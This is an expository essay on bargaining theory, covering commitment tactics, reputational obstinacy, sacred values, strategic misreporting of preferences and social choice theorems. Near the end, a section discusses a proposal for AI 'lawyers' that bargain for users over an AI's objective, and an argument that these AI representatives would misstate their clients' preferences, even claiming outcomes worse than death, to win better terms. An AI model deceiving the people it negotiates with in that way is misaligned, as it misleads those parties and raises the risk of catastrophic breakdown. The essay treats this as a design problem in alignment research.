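In Rubinstein's model, B can ignore A's claim that an offer is final, because A would still prefer to continue bargaining if B refused. B has to take the claim seriously if A can make it true. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

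His main example is a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer says he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller doesn't believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, so he would refuse it. If the seller can still gain from selling at $16,000, the seller's best choice is to accept.

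An arbitrator who used the parties' current utilities would also reward the bet. If the seller's lowest acceptable price is $14,000, the Nash solution is a price of $17,000 before the bet and $16,000 after it. (Lotteries over prices up to $20,000 don't change this.) To avoid rewarding such manoeuvres, the arbitrator would need to know what the buyer's utilities were before the bet.

Schelling points out a weakness in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. If the third party accepts, it gets something instead of nothing, and the original negotiation starts again. To prevent this, the buyer needs a third party who is hard to reach, or too many third parties for the seller to deal with.

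Most commitments are less artificial. Union officials who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would accept less than $2. The officials would then lose their jobs if they compromised, and management knows it. A government may send negotiators whose instructions only the legislature can change, when the legislature won't meet for months. Diplomats may make public statements at home that would make any concession humiliating. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it confirmed repeatedly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

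These tactics work only if the other side knows about the commitment and believes it. Publicity therefore helps the party with an audience, and the other party may insist on secret talks. A union that will soon negotiate with many other employers can point to the bargains a concession would spoil, while an employer with a single plant cannot.

Being strong or clever may be a disadvantage in bargaining. In Schelling's example, a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

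### If both sides bind themselves

Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. Whoever says them first wins, because the other person can only take the offer or lose the deal. But if people bargain by letter, both may make a final offer this way before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Someone who can't receive letters has an advantage, because they can't be deterred by a letter from making their own commitment.

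Nash's game of simultaneous demands has the same difficulty. It has many equilibria in which the demands are compatible, but also some in which the parties fail to agree. For example, if A and B each insist on all 100 units, neither can gain by asking for less, because the other has demanded everything. Vincent Crawford (1982) let the parties back down, with a penalty that they learn only after making their demands. According to Binmore and colleagues, he found that the talks could still fail, and that a larger penalty for backing down need not make failure less likely.

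John Harsanyi offered a more optimistic answer, based on a principle of the economist Frederik Zeuthen (1930). Suppose A demands 80 units and B demands 60. If A gives in, it gets 40 and loses half of what it asked for. If B gives in, it gets 20 and loses two thirds. A should give in, because it would lose a smaller share and so has less reason to risk getting nothing. This principle always favors the demand that gives the larger product of the two parties' gains, here B's (60 × 40 = 2,400) over A's (80 × 20 = 1,600). Parties who foresee this will open by demanding the Nash solution. But when both choose simultaneously whether to concede or hold out, there are other equilibria, and Harsanyi needed additional principles of rationality to exclude them.

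### Pretending to be obstinate

A party can rarely be certain that its opponent is committed to a demand. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) suppose that each party has a small probability of being obstinate, meaning it always demands the same share and never accepts less. Otherwise it is rational, but it can imitate an obstinate party. A rational party that changes its demand reveals that it was pretending, and if the parties can make offers frequently, this is practically the same as conceding. Both therefore keep their demands until one concedes.

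Suppose that A and B each have a 1% chance of being obstinate, that obstinate parties demand 60 of the 100 units, and that the units lose 5% of their value with each week of waiting. A could concede now and get 40 units. If A waits a week, A loses 5% of those 40 units, or 2 units, but gets 60 instead of 40 if B concedes during the week. A is therefore indifferent between conceding and waiting if B's chance of conceding is about 10% a week. In equilibrium each party concedes at this rate, since otherwise the other would concede immediately or never concede.

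As the weeks pass without a concession, each party becomes more convinced that the other is obstinate. After about 46 weeks both are certain, because a rational party would have conceded by then. Because a rational party is indifferent between conceding now and waiting, it expects only the 40 units it could have had by conceding at the start. Delay destroys about 20 of the 100 units. If obstinate parties demand 80, each rational party expects 20, and delay destroys about 60.

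The outcome is less wasteful if the demands differ. Suppose A's side demands 60 and B's side demands 80, with everything else as before. B can get 40 by conceding, so it loses 2 units a week by waiting, while A can get only 20 and loses 1 unit a week. To keep B willing to wait, A has to concede at a rate of 5% a week, while B needs a rate of only 2.5% to keep A willing. A week of holding out is therefore stronger evidence of obstinacy from A than from B. A would need 92 weeks to convince B that it is obstinate, and B would need twice as long to convince A.

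B makes up the difference by conceding immediately with probability 90%. If it doesn't, A's estimate of the chance that B is obstinate rises from 1% to 10%, and B then also needs 92 weeks to convince A.

| Demands of A and B | Chance that B concedes at once | What a rational A expects | What a rational B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 80 and 80 | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 60 and 80 | 90% | 56 | 40 |

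A more moderate demand puts a party in a stronger position. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, explain that rational parties therefore have a reason to imitate moderate types when they can choose which type to imitate. The effect grows as obstinacy becomes rarer. If only one party in 10,000 on each side is obstinate, B concedes immediately with probability 99%.

Abreu and Gul allow for obstinate types with many different demands. They prove that as both sides' chances of being obstinate shrink towards zero together, delay disappears and each party gets roughly the share it would get in Rubinstein's model with quick offers. With the discount rates from the earlier example, A again gets about 67 units. The possibility of obstinacy thus leads to a single division, which depends on how patient each party is.

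This changes if one side is much more likely to be obstinate than the other. If A's chance of being obstinate shrinks towards zero while B's stays the same, B gets the largest share that any obstinate party on its side would demand. Roger Myerson had found in 1991 that if only B might be obstinate, B gets about what it demands even if it is less patient than A. A would refuse B's demand only if it expected B to give way soon. Each time B doesn't, A becomes surer that B never will, and when offers are frequent, A gives in almost immediately.

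In a variant by Shinsuke Kambe (1999), nobody is obstinate at first, but each party may become attached to its own opening demand. If A and B are equally patient, and A has a 10% chance of becoming attached and B a 1% chance, they immediately agree on 67 units for A and 33 for B. If the chances are 0.1% and 0.01%, the split is 57 and 43, so the same tenfold difference matters less when both chances are smaller.

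People seem to imitate obstinate opponents. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran the Abreu-Gul model in a laboratory with obstinate types built in. Their subjects copied these types, broadly as the theory predicts.

Reputation can also make threats matter again. In Dilip Abreu and David Pearce's 2007 model, as Fanning and Wolitzky describe it, the parties can help or hurt each other while they bargain. As obstinate parties become very rare, the outcome approaches Nash's solution with threats, provided that each party might be an obstinate one who makes exactly the demand and the threat that Nash's theory prescribes. Alexander Wolitzky (2011) showed that this result depends on obstinate parties truthfully announcing how they will behave later.

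### All or nothing

A party may also refuse to compromise because of what it wants. Suppose B needs at least 80 of the 100 units, perhaps to finish a bridge that would be useless unfinished. Its utility is 1 if it gets 80 or more and 0 otherwise. A values every unit equally, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

If A and B can only agree on fixed divisions, the Nash solution gives B 80 units. Any smaller amount leaves B with no gain, so the product of their gains is zero, and any larger amount takes units from A that B doesn't need. A, left with 20 units, could complain that B gets most of the resource because a smaller share is of no use to B.

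Lotteries remove this advantage. Let B get 80 units with probability q, with A getting the other 20. Otherwise A gets everything. A then expects 100 − 80q units, and the product of gains is

q × (100 − 80q),

which is largest when q is 0.625. B gets its 80 units with probability 62.5%, or 50 units on average, and A also expects 50.

Without lotteries, the only concession A could ask for would leave B with no utility. With a lottery, A can offer B a chance of getting all 80 units, and B loses only 1% of its maximum utility for each percentage point of chance it gives up. B's utility is then proportional to its expected number of units, so B is in the same position as someone who values every unit equally.

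The same calculation works for other thresholds:

| Fewest units B can use | Units to B without lotteries | Chance that B gets them with lotteries | Units B expects with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 83% | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 62.5% | 50 |
| 95 | 95 | 53% | 50 |

Once B's expected share reaches 50, a higher threshold doesn't increase it and only lowers B's chance of getting what it wants. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is slightly less favorable to B when lotteries are possible. With a threshold of 80, it gives B a 56% chance of getting what it wants, because A can then also expect 56% of its own maximum.

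### When there is no lottery

Nash's theory assumes that the parties can sign binding contracts to randomise. If nobody can enforce the result, the party that loses the draw can return to its original demand. The solution then depends on B keeping its word after losing, when B has nothing to gain from doing so.

Taking turns can replace a lottery if the decision recurs, but not if the parties make it only once, as when they decide whether to flood a valley. If A and B divide 100 units every year, B could have 80 in five years out of every eight, with A taking everything in the other three. A would average 50 units, as with the lottery. This works only if B has some use for a bridge that is open five years in eight, and if each party hands over control when its turn ends. The second condition is a serious problem for groups that would refuse to share power later.

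B may also object to the lottery itself. Somebody who believes that a burial ground must never be sold may think it just as wrong to stake it on a draw. If B considers even a 99% chance of keeping the ground no better than losing it, every lottery short of certainty has zero utility for B. The Nash solution then gives B the full 80 units again. Such preferences violate the assumptions behind the utility numbers, which imply that a small enough risk of a bad outcome is always acceptable for the sake of some gain. They also restore the advantage that lotteries removed, so a party might gain by lying about its values.

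### Sacred values

Some people do reject trades in this way. *On the Resolution of Conflicts Over Sacred Goods* (Eswaran and Neary, 2018) defines a sacred good as one that people value partly out of duty and not only for its benefits. It gives the example of land that a group has held for many generations and sees as part of its identity. People who hold land sacred find it repugnant to exchange it for money or other material goods.

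Much of the evidence they review suggests that these refusals are more than a tactic. Ginges and colleagues (2007), for example, surveyed Israelis and Palestinians about possible settlements. Israelis who had rejected any compromise became more willing to consider one if Palestinians recognised Israel's right to exist. Palestinians with equally firm views softened if Israel apologised for their displacement in the 1948 war. We would expect a negotiator who was merely holding out for a better deal to respond to material offers, but these people responded to words that gave them no land or money.

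Sachdeva and Medin (2009) found similar patterns among Hindus and Muslims in India who disagreed about Kashmir and the Babri mosque. Eswaran and Neary also cite brain imaging by Berns and colleagues (2012), in which sacred values engaged regions that process right and wrong, while ordinary values engaged regions that weigh costs and benefits. Surveys and brain scans are limited evidence about negotiation, however, since it is much easier to say one would consider a compromise than to give up a holy site.

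Sincere values can still serve a tactical purpose. The union officials in Schelling's example gain from having members who will not accept less than $2, and political leaders, who may be bluffing, can gain in the same way from citizens who sincerely refuse to give up sacred land. Research by Sheikh and colleagues (2012, 2013) indicates that religious and cultural rituals can turn an ordinary preference into a sacred one, especially when a group feels threatened. Eswaran and Neary suggest that this may have helped groups survive, because people who regard their land as sacred will make greater sacrifices to defend it. They admit the evidence for this explanation is still weak.

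Sacred values are also less absolute than they sound. People who refuse to exchange a sacred good for money will sometimes exchange it for another sacred good, or accept a material benefit presented as serving a sacred purpose. For this reason, Eswaran and Neary do not model a sacred value as outranking everything else. A group with such a preference would keep its land even if that meant its own extinction, and they think few people would go so far. Even if nobody describes it as a trade, groups at war have to weigh land against lives.

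In their own model, the land is divisible and each group values every part of it equally. Before any talks, each government decides whether to pay for a campaign to soften its people's views, for example by preparing them to acknowledge the other side's claim. Negotiation is possible only if both governments pay for one. Otherwise they fight, and the expected result of the fighting is the disagreement point.

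If the two groups have equal bargaining power, they negotiate the same division that war would have produced, without the losses war causes. Holding the land sacred therefore gets neither group a larger share, but it does make talks harder to start. Whether they start usually depends on the weaker group, which has less to gain from a settlement and so less reason to undertake the campaign. Talks become less likely if one side is much stronger militarily, or if either side thinks the mediator is biased against it.

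These findings make it risky for an arbitrator to enter a sacred value as a fixed threshold like B's 80 units. A group might refuse any amount of money for a hectare of land and then give up part of it after an apology, so its response to an offer without such gestures doesn't show the least it would accept.

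## Exaggeration: gaining by reporting stronger preferences than one has

An arbitrator rarely knows the parties' utilities and usually has to ask for them. If the answers affect the division, the parties have a reason to lie. Under a rule that adds up utilities on a common scale, a party can get almost everything just by multiplying all its numbers by 1,000. This multiplication doesn't change the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, but they still depend on how soon a party's utility flattens and how it values failure, and a party can lie about both.

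### Claiming to be insatiable

Suppose again that A and B are dividing 100 loads of firewood. A's utility is linear in its share, and B's is the square root of its share. If B claims that it values every load as much as the first, the arbitrator sees two linear utility functions and splits the firewood equally.

| Utility that B claims | Units to B, Nash | Units to B, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
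| y^0.5 (true) | 33.3 | 38.2 |
| y^0.75 | 42.9 | 45.0 |
| y | 50 | 50 |

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied this kind of lie. They assumed that reports must be concave, so nobody can claim that later units are worth more than earlier ones. Each party's best report under the Nash solution is then a linear utility function, whatever the other party reports. If A reported a square-root function too, B would get 50 units by being honest and 66.7 by claiming to be insatiable.

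This is because a party's share rises with the elasticity of its utility function. A concave function that starts at zero has an elasticity of at most 1, and a linear one reaches that limit. Claiming linear utility also benefits a party under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives a party less the more concave its utility function is.

If both parties follow this advice, they split the firewood equally. None is wasted as long as both have some use for every load, but the split no longer depends on how much use each has for it. A gets 16.7 units less than if both had been honest. On the 0-to-1 scale, A's utility falls from 0.67 to 0.50, while B's rises only from 0.58 to 0.71. The lie moves firewood to the person who benefits less from it if B's curve reflects a cabin that is already warm, but if B merely dislikes gambling, it cancels a penalty that was hard to justify.

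Gómez (2003) describes the equal split in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* as biased towards the more risk-averse party, which had more room to lie. A, the less risk-averse party, was already at the limit and could not exaggerate.

A party that wants only 10 units has no reason to lie under the Nash solution, because it gets all 10 by reporting honestly. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it gets only 9.1 if it reports honestly, but it can get the full 10 by claiming to want 11.1. If it claimed to be insatiable, it would receive 50 units and have no use for 40 of them.

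### Lies that suit other rules

Gómez argues that the restriction to concave reports makes sense if an arbitrator can enforce it, but not if people are bargaining on their own. He therefore lets the parties claim to love risk. If their claims imply they would rather gamble than accept a fixed division, a coin toss decides who gets everything.

No report is now best against every other report, and there are many equilibria. Any division that both parties really prefer to the coin toss can result, so B could end up with anything from 25 to 50 units. A party that can commit to its report first has an advantage. If A commits first, it could claim that getting 75 units for certain is no better than a coin toss for all 100. B's best replies would then leave it with 25 units or the coin toss, which B values equally. Both parties may also claim too much and end up with the coin toss, which is worse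 for both than some divisions they could have had.

If the arbitrator maximises the sum of 0-to-1 utilities, the best lie is to claim to be satisfied sooner than one really is. Against an honest A, B can claim to want only 90 units. Each unit given to B then adds 1/90 to the sum, compared with 1/100 for each unit given to A, so B gets all 90. A can respond by claiming to want only 89, and the two can keep undercutting each other until both claim to want just 50, which again leads to an equal split.

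### Exaggerating on one issue to win another

With several issues, a party can also lie about which it cares about most. In the earlier example with two yes/no issues, A values winning the first at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, and B values each at 0.5. If both are honest, the Nash solution gives the first issue to A and the second to B, so A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.5.

Suppose B claims to value the issues at 0.8 and 0.2. B still wins the second issue for certain, and now has a 37.5% chance of winning the first, because giving it up appears to be a large sacrifice. B's true utility rises to 0.69, and A's falls to 0.56. B can get 0.72 by claiming a value just below 0.9 for the first issue.

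Exaggerating too much hurts B. If B claims to value the first issue at 0.95, it seems to care about that issue even more than A does. A then wins the second issue for certain, B wins the first with 56% probability, and B's true utility is only 0.28. B therefore needs to know A's preferences fairly precisely to choose the best lie.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Lying in negotiations* that if B knows A's preferences, every bargaining solution that uses only the parties' utilities and the disagreement point is "maximally vulnerable to lying". B can consider all the agreements that A would reach with some possible partner, choose its favourite, and pretend to be that partner.

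How much harm this does depends on which agreements A could reach with anyone. Under the Nash solution between two parties, each gets at least half of its largest possible gain. This follows from the inequality used to derive the implied weights, if we compare the solution with the outcome that is best for A and gives B nothing. An honest A therefore gets at least 0.5, no matter how B lies about the two issues. With ten parties, the same argument guarantees each only a tenth of its largest possible gain.

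A can also defend itself by lying about its preferences. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies two parties who divide several goods and both choose their reports strategically. Under a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, the equilibria include every division that a market with equal incomes could produce from the parties' true preferences. In this market, prices are set so that everything is sold, and nobody can buy more of a good than exists. Sobel's later paper, *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, finds a similar result for the rule that maximizes the sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1.

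In the example, we can treat chances of winning the two issues as the goods. In one equilibrium, A falsely claims to value both issues equally, as B really does. A wins the first issue and B the second, as they would if both were honest. A hides how much it cares about the first issue so that B cannot demand more in return for it. In another equilibrium, B claims to share A's values of 0.9 and 0.1, and A gets 0.5 while B gets 0.72. Outcomes between these two are also possible. In each case the parties submit identical preferences, which don't determine who should win which issue, so Sobel lets them also submit rules for breaking such ties.

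These equilibria are efficient, but *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) notes that strategic reports can also lead to outcomes that waste opportunities for trade. Kıbrıs extends Sobel's result to any number of parties and, under additional conditions, to shared goods that everyone pays for. He suggests that a planner could avoid the wasteful outcomes by accepting only linear reports. With more than two parties, his proof that this works assumes that everyone prefers having some of every good to lacking one entirely.

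### Lying when people can only like or dislike things

Aziz and Brown (2020) show in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* that not asking people how much they care does not always prevent exaggeration. In their example, five people will each get one of five items, possibly by lottery, and can say only whether they like each item. Persons 1 and 2 like only the first item, persons 3 and 4 like only the second, and person 5 likes the other three. If they fail to agree, they get the items completely at random.

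When everyone is honest, the Nash solution gives persons 1 and 2 a 50% chance each of getting the first item. Suppose person 2 claims to like the second item as well. Person 2 would then seem to have a 40% chance of getting a liked item without an agreement, instead of 20%. To compensate for this higher fallback, the Nash solution raises person 2's chance of getting the first item to 55% and adds a 10% chance of getting the second, while persons 1, 3 and 4 each have only a 45% chance of getting an item they like.

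The lie works by raising person 2's fallback. Aziz and Brown report that no person or group can gain by lying about which items they like if the arbitrator maximises the product of utilities without subtracting a fallback and doesn't require everyone to get exactly one item. But people can gain by lying if they can also say how much less they value the items they don't like. In another of their examples, someone who values one item at 10 and each of the others at 1 claims to value the others at 8, and raises their own utility from 10 to about 10.4.

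### Why honesty is hard to reward

Economists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that few voting rules are strategy-proof. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that select one outcome from people's rankings, let people rank the outcomes in any order, and allow at least three outcomes to win. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that the same person's favourite always wins.

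Asking for utilities and allowing lotteries doesn't help much. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that if a strategy-proof rule always selects an outcome everyone ranks first when there is one, it must let a dictator decide, drawn at random with fixed probabilities. Nobody gains by exaggerating under such a rule, but it never selects a compromise that is nobody's first choice. If A and B each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.9, a random dictator drawn with equal probability gives each of them 0.5 on average, while the Nash solution gives them 0.9.

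The theorem doesn't apply if there are only two outcomes or if the possible preferences are limited. With two outcomes, a majority vote is strategy-proof. Preferences are limited, for example, when people choose a number and each wants it as close as possible to their own ideal. Selecting the median ideal is then strategy-proof. Both methods discourage exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel.

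When people divide goods, we can assume that everyone wants more of each, which also limits their possible preferences. An equal split is strategy-proof because it ignores the reports, but it wastes opportunities to trade when there are several goods. Lin Zhou showed in 1991 that when two people exchange several goods, a strategy-proof rule cannot always be efficient unless it is dictatorial.

Payments in money can get around these results by making exaggeration expensive. Suppose that A would pay $30 to have a street closed to cars, while B and C would pay $10 and $15 to keep it open. Since $30 is more than their combined $25, the street is closed, and A pays $25, the loss this imposes on B and C. A's report affects whether the street is closed but not how much A pays if it is. If closing the street were worth only $20 to A, claiming $30 would therefore leave A $5 worse off.

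This method, part of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves family, has drawbacks. The $25 cannot simply go to B and C as compensation, because they could then get more by overstating their losses. B and C also have no veto and end up worse off than before. And the method counts a dollar as equally important to everyone, which gives rich people more influence.

Chatterjee, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1978) propose a related scheme for a buyer and a seller in *Paying the Expected Externality for a Price Quote Achieves Bargaining Efficiency*. Each knows the worst price they would accept but has only a rough idea of the other's. In ordinary haggling, the seller asks for more than that price and the buyer offers less, so they miss some sales that would benefit both. Under the scheme, each receives a payment equal to the expected benefit of their own quote to the other. Each then has an interest in the total gain,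 which is largest when both quote honestly.

However, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when it is uncertain whether a sale is worthwhile, no scheme can secure every worthwhile sale, do without outside money and always leave both sides willing to take part. People may also ignore the incentive to be honest. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes experiments in which bargainers kept shading their bids even though honesty was strictly their best strategy. When people bargain over a shared objective, they may also have no suitable money to pay with, although a limited budget of votes, as in quadratic voting, can partly replace it.

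### Calling acceptable outcomes worse than failure

A party can also lie about how much it minds failure. Suppose A and B both have linear utility and would get nothing if the talks failed, but B claims that it would prefer no deal to less than 40 units. If the arbitrator believes this, B gets 70 units and A gets 30. The guarantee that A gets at least half of its largest possible gain no longer protects it, because B's claim has ruled out the agreements best for A.

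If A makes the same claim, they are back to 50 each. If each claims to need at least 60, no division satisfies both claims, so they get nothing, even though both would have preferred any division that gave each something.

How far they should go depends on what they know about each other. Suppose that each party's real fallback is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, and that only the party itself knows what it is. A model of sealed bids by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson (1983) then has an equilibrium in which a party with a fallback of t claims to have 25 + 2t/3. (Above 75 units the formula no longer exaggerates, but such a party never reaches an agreement anyway.)

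| Real fallback | Claimed fallback | Chance of agreement if both are honest | Chance of agreement in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100% | 75% |
| 30 | 45 | 70% | 45% |
| 60 | 65 | 40% | 15% |

For a party with no fallback, claiming 26 units instead of 25 would improve its share by half a unit in the 75% of cases that end in agreement, an average gain of 0.375. But it would also raise the chance of failure by 1.5 percentage points. The lost deals would have given the party 25 units each, so the average loss is also 0.375. The party stops exaggerating at this point, where the gain equals the loss, but its negotiations already fail in a quarter of cases. Overall, 44% of the deals that would have benefited both parties fail.

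Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, bases a general model of bargaining on a similar trade-off. Each party chooses how tough to be, and being tougher wins a larger share but always raises the risk of breakdown. If the parties are alike, the only equilibrium is an equal split. If one party is more risk-averse, it gets less.

### Representatives who lie for everyone

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed that an AI system could get its objective from a bargain among all its users, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. She recognised that users would have an incentive to misstate their preferences, and suggested giving each of them a virtual "AI lawyer" to bargain for them as well as possible. Users would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and skilled liars would lose their advantage.

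Wei Dai replied that the lawyers would have the same incentive to lie as their clients. A lawyer could claim that its client considers some outcomes worse than death, when the client would much prefer them to death, in order to force an agreement that is better for the client. Each lawyer would keep lying until the benefit of a further lie no longer outweighed the added risk that no acceptable agreement remained. Dai concluded that the probability of everyone dying could not be zero. He compared this to the tragedy of the commons, since each lawyer considers the risk to its own client but not to everyone else. If the lawyers knew that failing to agree would really be less terrible than death, they would lie more, making failure more likely.

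The argument requires the lawyers to be uncertain about one another's claims. If everybody knew that both real fallbacks were zero, A and B could each claim 50 units. Neither could then gain by claiming more, and they would always agree. But other equilibria exist in which they fail to agree, as in Nash's game of simultaneous demands. In a large population with private preferences, some uncertainty seems inevitable.

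The lawyers would not reduce the 44% failure rate in the earlier example either, because the parties there already lie as well as possible. According to what economists call the revelation principle, any outcome people reach by lying strategically can also be reached from honest reports, using a rule that distorts the reports as the people would have. This makes the process fairer to people who are bad at lying, but it doesn't recover the lost agreements.

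Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and listed several alternatives. One was to build perfect lie detectors, though she wondered whether they could detect self-deception. A negotiator who has come to believe that any compromise would be intolerable would pass the test. So would someone who had deliberately acquired more demanding values before the talks, and using lie detectors might even encourage people to do this.

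Another was to infer preferences from what people did before they had any reason to lie. B's purchases of firewood in earlier winters, for example, would show that a few loads are enough. Kosoy questioned whether such data would contain enough information. Ordinary choices may reveal little about outcomes that nobody has faced, and people rarely choose between a bad agreement and a disaster. The method also works best the first time, because if B expects the arbitrator to look at its purchases, it has a reason to buy more firewood than it needs.

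She also suggested starting with assumptions about human values that exclude the most blatant lies. Requiring reports to be concave does something similar, since it prevents B from getting more than 50 units when A has linear utility. For fallbacks, the arbitrator could refuse to believe any claim above 50 units. Some division would then always satisfy both parties' claims, and both would claim 50 and be offered an equal split. But anyone whose real fallback was above 50 units would walk away. With fallbacks spread evenly between 0 and 100, the parties would reach a deal in 25% of cases, compared with 28% when they can lie freely and 50% if everyone were honest.

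## What social choice theory says about the weights

An arbitrator who knew everyone's true preferences would still have to decide how much each person's preferences should count. Social choice theory addresses this problem by studying rules for combining many people's preferences into one ranking of the options. Theorists usually set out conditions that a rule should meet and then prove which rules, if any, meet them all.

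### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow founded the modern theory with *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). In his framework, each person ranks the options, and a rule turns these rankings into a ranking for the group. The rule has to work for any combination of individual rankings and meet three further conditions:

- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
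- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences the group always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule can do all this when there are at least three options. Majority voting, for example, doesn't always produce a ranking. If one person ranks the options x, y, z, another y, z, x and a third z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

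Rankings don't record intensity, and the independence condition excludes even indirect signs of it. Suppose each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last. If three people rank x, y, z and two rank y, z, x, then y wins by 7 points to 6. If those two instead rank y, x, z, then x wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. One might take the two people's new ranking as a sign that they care less about getting y instead of x, since z no longer comes between them. Arrow's condition forbids the group to use that sign. (Nash's contraction independence often goes by the same name, but it concerns options that disappear while everyone's preferences stay the same.)

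Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that asking for utilities instead of rankings does not avoid the problem. If the group may use only people's preferences between x and y, we can set each person's utility to 1 for the option they prefer and 0 for the other, as with the ground-floor flat, so only the direction of each preference is left.

Peitler and Schlag consider this condition unreasonable and give an example from David Pearce (2021) to show why. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to y, which gives each of them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. Nearly everyone would choose y, because one more toy matters so little to a child who has 1,000. But to establish how little it matters, we have to compare the toy with something else, such as the risk of death a child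 would accept to get it. Arrow's condition requires us to ignore that comparison, because the deaths of the other four are not among the options.

### Comparing gains and comparing levels

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen asked which rules become possible if we can compare one person's utility with another's. He distinguished comparisons of units (whether A gains more than B loses) from comparisons of levels (whether A is worse off than B). We can test which comparisons a rule needs by changing the utility numbers in ways that preserve everything we claim to know. If the rule then selects a different option, it depends on information we don't claim to have.

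Suppose A and B have to choose between two plans:

| | A's utility | B's utility | Sum | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan x | 10 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 40 |
| Plan y | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 36 |

If we can compare units but not levels, we can add 10 to both of B's numbers. A still gains 4 from plan x and B still loses 2, so the sum still favours x. But A is now worse off than B under both plans, so a rule that helps the worst-off person switches from y to x.

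If we can compare levels but not units, we can replace 10, 6 and 4 with any numbers in the same order, such as 7, 6 and 1. Plan y is still better for the worst-off person, but now it also has the larger sum, 12 to 8.

| What we can compare | Examples of rules this allows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Units | The sum of utilities |
| Levels | Helping the worst-off person, then the next worst-off in case of a tie |
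| Both | Either of these, or a compromise that gives lower positions more weight |

The Nash product requires neither comparison, because rescaling a person's utility does not change which option has the larger product. But it requires a zero for each person. If we add 20 to A's utilities, y has the larger product instead of x, by 156 to 120. In bargaining, the disagreement point provides the zero. The Nash solution can avoid Arrow's theorem without comparing people's utilities because it compares x and y with a third outcome, failure, and Arrow's condition does not allow this.

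### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi (1955) added lotteries to the problem. He assumed each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Under the most important one, anyone who prefers x to y also prefers a 30% chance of x to a 30% chance of y when the other 70% is the same in both cases. Harsanyi required the group's preferences to satisfy the same axioms and to respect unanimity. He concluded that the group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

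The earlier example with two yes/no issues shows why. A's utility is 1 for winning both issues and 0.9 for winning only the first, while B values each issue at 0.5. If they fail to agree, both get 0. Let the group's utility be 0 if they fail to agree, w_A if A wins both issues, and w_B if B wins both.

Now suppose A wins the first issue and B the second. A 50% chance of this outcome, with failure otherwise, gives A 0.45 and B 0.25. They would get exactly the same from a lottery in which A wins both issues with probability 0.45, B wins both with probability 0.25, and they otherwise fail to agree. Both are indifferent between the two lotteries, so the group must be too:

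0.5 × W(A wins the first issue, B the second) = 0.45 w_A + 0.25 w_B.

The group's utility from this outcome is therefore 0.9 w_A + 0.5 w_B, a weighted sum of A's utility and B's. The same reasoning works for any other outcome.

The argument does not determine w_A or w_B. The group would give the first issue to A and the second to B for any w_A between five ninths of w_B and five times w_B. Outside that range, one party would win both issues. Karni and Weymark (2024) state the theorem precisely in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. The weights are positive if the group also prefers any change that benefits someone and harms nobody. For a given choice of units, they are unique if each person has a preference between some two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between. If we double all of A's utilities, we have to halve A's weight to get the same group preferences.

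Harsanyi saw the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism. Sen objected in 1976 that the utilities in the theorem describe choices between lotteries and need not measure well-being, an argument John Weymark later formalised. If B's square-root curve reflects caution and not a warm cabin, the group's weighted sum isn't a sum of well-being. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) argue that an analysis based on Harsanyi's theorem may overlook important questions of distribution.

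For a single decision, the theorem rules out almost nothing, because every outcome on the Pareto frontier has implied weights, though some of them may have to be zero. In the firewood example, giving everything to A is on the frontier, but its implied weight on B is zero. With any positive weight on B, giving B a little wood would raise the weighted sum, because √y rises so steeply at zero.

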